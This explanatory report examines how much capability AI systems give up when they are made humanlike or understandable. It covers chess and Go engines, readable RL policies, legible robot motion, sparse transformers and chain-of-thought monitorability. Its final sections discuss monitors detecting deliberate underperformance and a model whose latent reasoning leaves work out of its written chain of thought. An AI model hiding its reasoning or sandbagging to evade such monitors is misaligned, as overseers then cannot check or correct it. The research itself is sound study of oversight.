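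This underestimates the strength a humanlike engine gives up, because even at 0.5 the human model still guides the search, and the part of the network that judges positions was trained on human games. An engine without these restrictions could learn to judge positions by playing against itself, as Leela did.

The best evidence from games against people comes from Allie, a later chess program. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained it on 91 million Lichess games (*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, 2024). Allie processes a game the way a language model processes text, with moves in place of words. It predicts the next move, how long a person would think before making it, and who will win. It also resigns in hopeless positions, usually when a person would.

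One version of Allie searches more in positions where people would think longer, simulating an average of 50 continuations per move. It and several alternatives played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table shows how strongly each version played against people rated 2500, who are better than 99.6% of Lichess players.

| Program | Estimated rating against 2500-rated players | Human moves matched |
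|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the model closest to the opponent's rating | 2138 | 51.6% |
| Allie without search | 2136 | 55.7% |
| Allie with the same search for every move | 2318 | 55.9% |
| Allie with more search where people think longer | 2528 | 55.9% |

Search added almost 400 rating points without making the engine match human moves less often. Shifting the same amount of search to the positions where people think longest accounted for 210 of those points. Ratings calculated from lopsided matches are imprecise, which may be why Maia's rating is higher than expected from its record on Lichess.

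Allie's rating is well below that of an unrestricted engine. Stockfish has a setting that weakens it to a chosen rating by randomly making slightly worse moves more attractive. At the highest value, 3190, it is stronger than the world champion, according to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026). That rating is about 660 points above Allie's 2528, and a player 660 points behind should score about two points in a hundred games. Stockfish without the setting is stronger still. The two ratings come from different groups of players, so the real gap may be quite different.

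The humanlike requirement accounts for only part of the gap. Allie considers about 50 continuations per move, while the latest Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second. Zhang and colleagues also designed Allie to match its opponent's strength, not to reach a rating of 3000. A fair comparison would give two copies of the same engine the same computing power and require only one to play like a person. The c_puct experiment comes closest, but both of its programs learned from human games.

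People who played Allie often praised its style, and one wrote that it made human mistakes, unlike a low-level Stockfish. Others complained about blunders late in the game and long pauses when there was only one sensible move. All of them knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced what they noticed.

### Imitating the strongest players

The loss of strength also depends on which people the engine has to resemble. An engine that must play like someone rated 1100 has to lose to someone rated 1900, so its weakness is not a failure of the method. The lost strength matters only when the developer wants the engine to be as strong as possible while still recognisably human, and the best players are then the natural model.

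Maia's successors cover a wider range of players. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine separate models with one that takes the players' ratings as input. Maia-3, which uses the design in *Chessformer* (2026), is the most accurate predictor of human moves so far, according to *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026). But it is less accurate for players rated above about 2800, where it has few games to learn from.

Carlson's program, Matilda, adds an engine's calculations to Maia-3. It takes the 16 most likely moves according to Maia-3. Even among players rated above 3000, these include the move played 99.7% of the time. Stockfish scores each of the 16, and a small network learns how much to change Maia-3's probabilities based on those scores. In fast games between players rated above 3000, accuracy at predicting the move played rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

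To test whether the engine's scores were responsible, Carlson trained two copies of the network on the same data, one with the scores and one without. The copy without scores had an error only about 0.5% lower than Maia-3's. Adding the scores cut the error by a further 9.6% for players above 3000. The scores helped most in positions where Maia-3's top predicted move had a tactical flaw and the person avoided it.

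For players rated below 2800, Matilda hardly improved on Maia-3, but Carlson gave it engine scores for only a small share of those positions. The small improvement could mean that weaker players' choices owe little to calculation, or it could reflect the missing scores. For players rated 2500 to 2800, Matilda had scores only for the slower "rapid" games, which made up less than 3% of positions between 2700 and 2800. On those rapid games its error was 6.8% lower than Maia-3's, although part of that gain may come from Maia-3 having learned only from faster games.

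Carlson repeated the experiment in Go. The human model was a network that the developer of KataGo, a leading Go program, had trained on people's games to predict the moves of players of a given rank and period. KataGo can also combine this network with its own search to play in a human style. By contrast, Jacob and colleagues found that three KataGo networks trained by self-play matched professional moves only 35% to 43% of the time, compared with 57.8% for their own imitation network.

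Engine calculations helped predict the moves of Go professionals but not those of strong amateurs. The gain was about 2% for games from 2014–15, when almost no professional could have studied with a superhuman program, and about the same for games from 2025. The best players therefore seem to have found many of the engine's moves by their own calculation. If so, an engine that imitates professionals has to give up fewer strong moves than one that imitates amateurs. But Carlson's tests measure prediction, so they don't show how many rating points the difference is worth.

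### When other players' habits decide what a move is worth

In chess and Go, one player's gain is the other's loss. A forced checkmate works whatever habits the opponent has, so an engine can learn the best moves by playing itself. In games with partners, the value of a move depends on how other people respond to it.

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 of the 34 supply centres to win. Everyone writes their orders secretly and reveals them at the same time. A player is unlikely to win without help from others. Jacob and colleagues used a version in which players can't send each other messages, so each has to guess what the others will do.

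Suppose that in the board game Diplomacy, England and France can attack Germany in two ways. A familiar plan would gain each of them one supply centre and an unusual plan would gain them two, but either works only if both countries choose it. A program that has learned by playing copies of itself can rely on its partner to choose the unusual plan, so it values that plan at 2 and the familiar one at 1. If 80% of the people who play France would follow the familiar plan and 10% the unusual one, the familiar plan is worth 0.8 on average and the unusual one 0.2, so a program that ignores human habits picks the worse plan.

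The formula with λ helps here because Jacob and colleagues apply the penalty to every player in the search, which keeps both the program's own orders and its predictions of the other players' orders close to human ones. They tested the program by putting one copy in a game with six copies of another program that imitates people. If all seven played equally well, each would score 14.3%.

| λ | Average score |
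|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| 0 (search without a penalty) | 46.5% |

A small penalty for departing from human play raised the score by about six percentage points over search with no penalty, and the program also predicted human orders better. With a large penalty (λ = 0.1), the program predicted human orders as well as pure imitation did and still outscored its opponents, but it scored less than half as much as unrestricted search. So even in Diplomacy, a program does best when it stays somewhat close to human play, and it loses much of its strength when it has to stay very close.

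Against a more varied group of eight programs, the advantage over the best search without a penalty was only 1.6 points, about what chance could produce. That search already used knowledge of human play, because it considered only the 30 or so orders that the human model rated most likely, so the comparison probably understates how much such knowledge helps.

The opponents in all these games were programs, some of which had learned from human games. The results therefore show that human habits are useful against imitations of people, and a tournament with human players would be better evidence about people themselves. Jacob and colleagues cite other work in which programs that started from human play in Diplomacy stopped cooperating after further training by reinforcement learning. For the same reason, they expect a self-driving car to follow local customs at a four-way stop, even if a fleet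 of identical cars could cross faster by a rule of their own.

They also tested Hanabi, a card game in which the players cooperate, and report that adding search to imitation gave much better scores than imitation alone and predicted human moves at least as well. So search helps a humanlike player in a cooperative game, as it does in chess, but the result doesn't show how the program compares with one that ignores human play altogether.

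### Humanlike moves and understandable moves

The results above measure whether an engine plays the moves that people play. A person may recognize a move and still not know why it is good, and neither Maia nor Allie explains its moves. A beginner who copies Maia's captures and checks may be picking up a bad habit.

People can also understand moves that hardly anyone would play, as they did with AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) reports that AlphaGo's team had estimated a one-in-10,000 chance that a person would choose it.

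Suppose half of all experts would play the most natural alternative to such a move. By the formula, a humanlike engine with λ = 0.05 would play the unusual move as often as the natural one only if its chance of winning were about 43 percentage points higher. With λ = 0.02, the unusual move would still have to be 17 points better. An engine that must stay this close to human play would almost never play a move like AlphaGo's, even though people were able to understand it.

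An engine may therefore lose much more strength by playing like a person than by playing moves that people can follow. A developer who only wants moves that people can follow could let the engine play freely and explain its moves afterwards, much as Kim and Lee's translator rewrites a solution that another model has already found. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* takes this approach. It describes in words why an engine prefers one move to another, and scores the explanation by whether its chess ideas still hold in continuations that weren't used to produce it.

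This does not weaken the engine, but some moves may be hard to explain. Jacob and colleagues note that people find the play of superhuman programs hard to understand even when they can query the programs' analysis move by move. A move may be strong because of a long series of continuations with no single idea behind them. A player can check each one on a board and agree that the move wins, without learning anything that would help in the next game.

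## What do agents and robots lose when their policies or movements must be readable?

Maia and Allie have to choose familiar chess moves, but the rule that chooses them doesn't have to be readable. An agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each situation, and in most modern systems it is a neural network. People can require the policy itself to be a short program or a decision tree. They can also require the agent's behaviour to show what it is trying to do, which a robot arm could manage even if its network were unreadable.

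### Copying a network into a tree

A sparse decision tree for data in tables learns from recorded answers. An agent in a game has no such answers, only rewards that often arrive long after the action that earned them. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a network first and then made a tree copy it. Their method, VIPER, works like this:

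1. The network plays, and the algorithm records each situation and the network's action.
2. The algorithm trains a tree to predict those actions.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network never reached, so the algorithm records these as well, with the action the network would have taken.
4. The algorithm trains a new tree on everything recorded so far and goes back to step 3. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the best tree.

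VIPER also weights each situation by how much the worst possible action would reduce the network's predicted future reward. Suppose that in the video game Pong the ball is moving away from the player. The network predicts a win by 10 points, or by 9.9 if the player makes the worst move now, so the weight is 0.1. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, the worst move might cut the predicted margin to 8, for a weight of 2. The second situation then appears 20 times as often in the training data, so the tree's questions mostly deal with moments when a mistake would greatly reduce the reward.

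VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (counting both questions and endpoints) to reach a perfect score in Pong. The same procedure without weights needed 7,967.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

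Few people would read a decision tree with 769 nodes, although explaining one move takes at most 16 questions. A tree with 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21, so getting the last point took a tree about six times as large.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a program can prove facts about how they behave. Their tool found a flaw in the simplified Pong tree: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network handled that case correctly, so the error came from copying. It hadn't shown up in the average scores, which were equal. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, and the tool then proved that the corrected tree never loses. They couldn't rule out other errors in the network.

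### Driving with a short program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, also started from a trained network, but searched for a program that imitates it. A person first writes a sketch that fixes the program's general form and leaves the numbers and conditions open. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed only standard control formulas and if-statements that switch between them.

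One program they found controls acceleration with two of the car's 29 sensors. Its target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The acceleration is 3.97 times the gap between the target and the current engine speed, plus 0.01 times the sum of recent gaps, minus 48.79 times the latest change in engine speed. Neither sensor detects bends ahead, which may be one reason the program drives more slowly than the network.

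The program was 13% slower than the network on one training track and 45% slower on the other. But on four tracks that neither had seen, the program finished every time and the network always crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program did better only because it drove slowly, so they trained new networks with a smaller reward for speed. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, and the share of the new networks that finished each unseen track.

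| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedway (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| CG track 2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Alpine 2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The networks can therefore learn to drive on new tracks as well, and much of the program's advantage came from caution. But the cautious networks trained less reliably. Only 13 of 30 learned to finish the speedway and 4 of 15 learned to finish Aalborg, and the percentages cover only the networks that succeeded.

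Verma and colleagues' programs also did worse than networks on three simple control tasks. On the pole-balancing task, their best program averaged 183 out of 200 and the network averaged 198, while VIPER's three-node tree scored 200. Since a readable policy can get a perfect score on this task, the program's lower score came from the search or the sketch, not from the need to be readable.

### Larger tests and stronger networks

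Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 endpoints on ten tasks. The table shows six of the tasks, and higher numbers are better in every row.

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
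| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree was close to the network or better on eight of the ten tasks, but it lost 44% of the reward on the half-cheetah and 54% on the walker. A tree can look as good as a network because the network is weak. Bastani and colleagues' tree had lost only 4% on the half-cheetah, yet it scored about 1,000 points lower than Ringer and Tokic's tree. The two teams may have used different versions of the simulator, but the losses differ mostly because the network in the later study was twice as good.

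Ringer and Tokic then cut their trees down step by step. On one version of the spacecraft task, a tree with 1,024 endpoints kept 90% of the network's reward, and one with 32 kept 78%. The decline wasn't steady, as a tree with 126 endpoints kept only 62%. Rewards varied a lot from one landing to the next, so some of these differences are noise.

Atari games are harder because the input is an image. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, instead read the positions of objects, such as the ball and paddles, from the game's memory. Their trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight games. On robots, their trees matched the network on the half-cheetah and failed on the walker. Ringer and Tokic suggest their own tree lost so much performance on the half-cheetah because it had too few endpoints,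 but that is hard to reconcile with the success of these much smaller trees.

In a larger study, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 small policies, including trees, weighted sums and small neural networks, for 16 tasks. These policies almost always matched the original network on simple control tasks, but on average fell short on the robots and Atari games. In Seaquest, a submarine game described by 180 numbers, none of them reached the target score. Small neural networks failed too, so small size may be as much of a problem as tree structure. The researchers also made only about 400 policies for the Atari games, compared with 35,000 for the simple tasks, so they may have missed good Atari policies.

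Language models can now write the policy directly. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a Python program that plays an Atari game from a list of objects, then revises it after each game. In one run of Pong, a program that moved the paddle towards the ball's current height lost by 8 points. The model revised the program to aim the paddle at the height the ball would reach five steps later and to let the paddle stop only when it was closer to that target. The revised program won by 18.

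On three of six games, these programs beat a standard network trained for 20 million steps, but they trailed it on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. In Pong, where the best possible score is 21, the program trailed by at most three points and needed only about 25,000 steps of play. Ahmed and colleagues report the best single game in each run, so luck probably raised the scores. They didn't test whether people could follow the programs.

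### Why some trees fail

A decision tree's performance depends heavily on what it can test. In Pong, a good player needs to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle, which depends on the difference between two numbers. A tree that can test only one number at a time has to approximate this with many tests, like the tree that cut a diagonal into strips. When Kohler and colleagues removed tests of differences in 2024, no tree came close to the networks on Atari, however many nodes it had. Allowing these tests made the trees more accurate and only slightly harder to read, because people can easily understand a difference in height.

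Weighted sums of many measurements are harder to understand. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reduced a bridge maintenance policy to a decision tree with one question and two endpoints that performed about as well as a neural network. But the question was about a weighted combination of measurements, so counting the tree's nodes makes the policy look simpler than it is.

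The tree also needs someone to supply meaningful quantities, such as the ball's position. You can't tell much about that position from a single pixel, so a tree that reads raw pixels would need a huge number of tests. Reading objects from the game's memory avoids this problem, but a robot with a camera has no such memory. It would need a separate network to find the objects, and nobody could fully follow how that network works. The list of objects can also leave out something important. If the list for Seaquest omits the oxygen level, no tree can learn to surface in time, just as a concept bottleneck can't use a concept that isn't on its list.

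In Kohler and colleagues' 2025 study, the number of variables describing a situation was the best predictor of how large a good policy was and how long it took to compute an action. But it doesn't explain every result. The half-cheetah and the walker both have 17 variables and six joints to control, yet the study's trees failed only on the walker, which can fall over.

Some of the loss comes from training a decision tree to imitate a neural network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes a method, SYMPOL, that avoids this by training the tree directly on the game's rewards. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL earned significantly higher rewards than other ways of learning trees on several tasks.

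A readable policy can also be easier to correct. According to Seaquest's manual, players should rescue divers, but the game doesn't reward picking them up, so both the network and the tree learned to shoot enemies and left the divers underwater. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the tree that sends the submarine up once it has a diver. The share of games in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

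### Movements that show their goal

When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, a straight path is the most efficient, but a person watching can't tell until late which cup the arm will take. Anca Dragan and colleagues called a motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer its goal from the first part of it, and predictable if it is what someone who already knows the goal would expect, which is usually the straight path.

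Their model assumes that the observer expects efficient movement. As *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) restates it, the score of a possible goal G, when the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, is

exp(−(length of path so far) − (shortest distance from Q to G) + (shortest distance from S to G)).

The expression in brackets is the negative of the detour the arm would have made if G were its goal. Dividing each goal's score by the sum of all the goals' scores gives probabilities.

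Suppose two cups are 1 metre ahead, one 10 cm to the left of centre and one 10 cm to the right, and the arm is reaching for the right one. On the curved path, the hand first moves to a point 50 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right, then turns towards the cup. At that point it has travelled 58.3 cm and is 53.9 cm from the right cup and 64.0 cm from the left. The straight distance from the start to either cup is 100.5 cm, so the detour is 11.7 cm for the right cup and 21.8 cm for the left. With lengths in units of 10 cm, the scores are e^(−1.17) = 0.31 for the right cup and e^(−2.18) = 0.11 for the left, so the probability that the arm is reaching for the right cup is 0.31/0.42, or about 73%.

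| Distance ahead | Straight path: probability of the right cup | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 52% | 60% |
| 50 cm | 55% | 73% |
| 75 cm | 63% | 77% |
| Average, with weights 3, 2 and 1 | 55% | 67% |
| Total length | 100.5 cm | 112.2 cm |

The legibility score is the weighted average, with larger weights early on because early clues are more useful. A different unit of length would change the probabilities, but the curved path would still be clearer at every point.

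The arm still picks up the right cup, but it travels 12% further on the curved path, which takes more time and energy. If the hand moves at 50 cm per second, it arrives about a quarter of a second later. This loss may be worth it to a person working beside the arm. If they act once the probability reaches 63%, they would wait 1.5 seconds on the straight path and less than 1.2 on the curved one, so they could start their own task at least 0.3 seconds earlier.

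An even wider curve could be more legible, so Dragan and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the path's length. The size of the penalty determines how far the arm can detour.

The calculation describes an imagined observer. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier studies with people confirmed that legible motion conveys a robot's intent better, and others found that it can make people feel safer and trust the robot more. But *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that researchers usually write the observer model by hand. If real people expect something other than the shortest path, the arm may take a detour without making its intent any clearer.

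### Plans that people expect

A robot's whole plan can puzzle people even when they know its goal, because they may not know what the robot knows. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studies this problem as explicable planning. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) defines an explicable plan as one that the robot can carry out and that would be close to optimal if the person's picture of the situation were right. Such a plan may be worse than the robot's best plan.

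Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to a nurse. The nurse thinks the main corridor is quickest, but the robot has detected a wet floor there and would have to go slowly.

| Route | Real time | Time the nurse thinks it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 100 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Back corridor | 70 seconds | 90 seconds |

If the robot takes the main corridor, as the nurse expects, the delivery takes 100 seconds, 30 more than by the back corridor. If it takes the back corridor, the nurse will think it chose a route 30 seconds slower than the best one. A designer can add each route's real time to the delay she thinks it adds, multiplied by a weight w, and choose the route with the lower total. The main corridor's total is 100 and the back corridor's is 70 + 30w, so the robot should take the main corridor only if w is more than 1.

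The robot could also tell the nurse that the floor is wet. If she needs 10 seconds to read the message, the back corridor takes 80 seconds in all, which is still less than the main corridor. The route also no longer looks strange to her, because she knows about the floor. The robot needs to explain this only once while the floor stays wet, so the added time per delivery shrinks with each trip, while the expected route adds 30 seconds every time.

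*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) tested explanations of this kind on people. The results suggest that people understand them and think they are necessary to explain a plan. Some participants who wrote their own explanations also compared the plan's cost with the cost of alternatives, so a nurse might want to hear both that the main corridor is wet and that it would take 30 seconds longer.

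All of this depends on the robot knowing what the person believes. If the nurse has already seen the wet floor, a robot that takes the main corridor because it thinks she expects that wastes 30 seconds and puzzles her. A robot can learn people's expectations from experience with them, but that takes time and can go wrong. If the robot and the person share the same correct beliefs, the plan the person expects is also the best one, and the robot loses nothing by following it.

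## Does the cost grow as systems become more capable?

The hospital robot had one piece of information that the nurse lacked, and a ten-second message conveyed it. A more capable system may rely on many things that its readers don't know, so developers might have to give up more capability to keep its output understandable. That depends partly on why the output is hard to follow.

Suppose a model writes a 10-step solution, and a teacher has a 99% chance of following each step. She follows the whole solution 90% of the time. If a harder problem needs 100 steps, she follows the whole solution only 37% of the time, even though her chance of following each step is the same. A weaker reader with a 90% chance of following each step does about as badly on the 10-step solution, following all of it 35% of the time.

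The teacher's failures on the long solution are mostly slips. If a colleague also reads it and slips independently, there is a 99% chance that they don't both slip on the same step. The weaker reader may fail because he never learned the method, and a colleague with the same education wouldn't know it either. The model would have to explain the method, or the reader would have to learn it. So a harder task mainly takes more of the readers' time, but an outmatched reader may need knowledge that more reading time doesn't provide.

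### Forcing most connections to zero

A neural network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. In an ordinary, "dense" network nearly all of them are nonzero, so each unit affects thousands of others and its role is hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights had to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, tightening the limit gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

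The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, another algorithm removed as many units as it could while keeping the model's error below a fixed limit. The remaining part is called a circuit, and its size is the number of connections in it. When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

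The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that record to the end of the text. Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for "open bracket" over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar capability failed in the same way, so studying the readable model had revealed a weakness in the unreadable ones too.

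Changes to the size and training of the models affected capability and readability differently:

| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number nonzero | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

The middle row is the best evidence that making a model readable can reduce its capability less as the model gets larger. A larger model with the same number of connections spreads them over more units, so each unit has fewer, and training can arrange them in more ways. But the larger model also takes more computing. Graphics chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers. According to Gao and colleagues, the H100, a common graphics chip, does about 989 trillion operations a second on that work and about 60 trillion on everything else, so their training software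 still does the multiplications for connections set to zero.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Leike thought a hundredfold increase might sometimes be acceptable for safety research. Better training methods and software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it ever to close, because chips can't process scattered numbers as efficiently as full tables. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, but they hope to reach the capability of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

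All 20 tasks were easy and stayed the same as the models grew, so the improvement with size doesn't show what happens when a more capable model does something harder. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and acknowledge that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Circuit size is also only a proxy for understanding. The researchers tried another proxy, whether they could replace each unit's range of values with a simple on or off. By that measure, models with more nonzero weights tended to do better, the reverse of the result for circuit size. Three of the circuits made sense to people who studied them, but the team chose those three for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each.

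*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), tests single weights instead of circuits. Their program removes a weight and finds the passages where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". The rule passes if keeping the weight only where the rule applies restores at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping it only elsewhere restores at most 25%. The researchers repeated the test on ten new pieces of text.

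About 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable short explanation. A cleaner comparison comes from two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, where 9.6% of weights had such an explanation in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity therefore makes single weights easier to explain, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable short explanation. Some of these barely affect the model's output, but even among weights with large effects, only about a quarter could be explained this way.

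A developer could also leave the capable, dense model alone and train a sparse one to imitate its internal steps. Gao and colleagues tried this with "bridges", which translate between the hidden representations of the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. The dense model keeps all its capability, as the solver does in Kim and Lee's system, but people read the sparse model instead, and training it takes extra computing. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computing by building the sparse model only for a narrow and important set of situations, such as those in which a model might deceive someone.

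### Swapping a large model for a smaller one

Written reasoning can make a system understandable with a smaller loss of capability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

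OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times the pretraining compute of the smallest, and then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long it thinks, and compared models that did equally well on graduate-level science questions, competition maths and programming contests.

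A smaller model that reasons for longer can often do at least as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. The smaller model is probably easier to monitor because it does less computation for each token it writes, so it has to write down more of the reasoning that a larger model can do in its hidden representations.

The monitorability tax is the burden a developer accepts in making the swap, such as extra computing or a small loss of capability. The table illustrates both with invented numbers.

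| Option | Computing per token | Tokens per problem | Total computing | Problems solved | Monitoring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71% | 0.50 |
| Large model, more effort | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 73% | 0.55 |
| Small model, high effort | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 71% | 0.75 |

A developer who replaces the first option with the third solves as many problems but uses twice as much computing. If she was willing to spend 20,000 units anyway, she gives up two percentage points of accuracy to raise the monitoring score from 0.55 to 0.75. OpenAI reports this pattern of a slight loss of capability and a large gain in monitorability. Its comparison leaves out waiting time, which could matter a great deal because the small model has to write 20 times as much as the large one does at low effort.

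OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tradeoff might be different on unfamiliar tasks.

Developers can swap in a smaller model only when it can match the larger one by thinking longer. If the largest model already runs at high effort on problems that no smaller model can solve, extra computing doesn't help, and the developer has to give up those problems or accept lower monitorability. So the monitorability tax is probably modest for everyday work and highest for the hardest tasks the newest model can do.

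### What further training does

Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without making it larger. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and didn't fall materially afterwards, though the company warned that much larger runs might still reduce it.

One test in those runs, which checks whether a model deliberately answers badly, had seemed to show monitorability dropping late in training. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the drop to noise. The test compares 30 answers to each problem with a prompt that invites bad answers and 30 without. Late in training the model had mostly stopped giving bad answers when invited to, but chance still produced a small difference between the two sets on many problems, and the old method counted these as real cases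 for the monitor to catch. The new method uses some of the answers to decide whether a problem counts and the rest to score it. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, which is too few for the corrected test to show that monitorability held up.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of problem. They mostly tested monitorability by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the hint had changed the answer. The table gives the average change in the score.

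| Training problems | Best gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the best result from the first 300 steps, and the second measures later progress from that result. A lucky early result would therefore make the early gains look too large and the later ones too small. Still, most of the improvement came early for every kind of problem.

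In most of these runs, capability kept rising while monitorability levelled off. The link between them was weak and sometimes negative, so it is hard to give a single rate at which one is traded for the other. Training on all four kinds of problem improved both. Training only on instruction following, where the model has to meet stated requirements, gave the largest early gain in monitorability, but capability did not keep rising as it did with the other training.

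Xiong and colleagues also took models trained on the other three kinds of problem and gave them 600 more steps of instruction following. The larger model's best score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 for one that had no such training, and the smaller model's was 0.566, compared with 0.420. These models trained for 1,200 steps in total and the comparison models for 800, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. If the gain holds up, developers could recover monitorability by choosing the training problems well, though training would take longer.

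### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

In October 2025, Emmons and colleagues found that several leading models wrote highly monitorable reasoning on difficult benchmarks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the more capable GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the technical documentation described the drop as significant at most output lengths. Shorter reasoning therefore can't fully explain the drop.

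Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's description of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though its chain of thought was still legible and informative.

Greater capability could directly explain Astra's drop. If a model needs to write out its reasoning only on tasks that are hard for it, each improvement lets it complete more tasks without doing so. OpenAI reported that the set of tasks Astra can complete without a chain of thought had "greatly expanded". Astra would then be less monitorable on old benchmarks even if its reasoning on new, harder problems stayed as open as before.

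Xiong and colleagues' results complicate this account, because their models were less monitorable on harder tasks. The two findings may be compatible. A demanding problem might force a model to write out its steps, while a 4-billion-parameter model might write confused, uninformative text about a problem far beyond its ability. Nobody has tested this explanation across models of very different capability.

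Astra's design may have contributed too. Fortune (2026) described reports that Astra runs text through some of its layers repeatedly, a form of latent reasoning that leaves part of the work out of the written chain of thought. OpenAI researchers called the coverage alarmist and said the company had limited its use of the technique. Astra differs from Sol in capability, training and perhaps architecture, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered.

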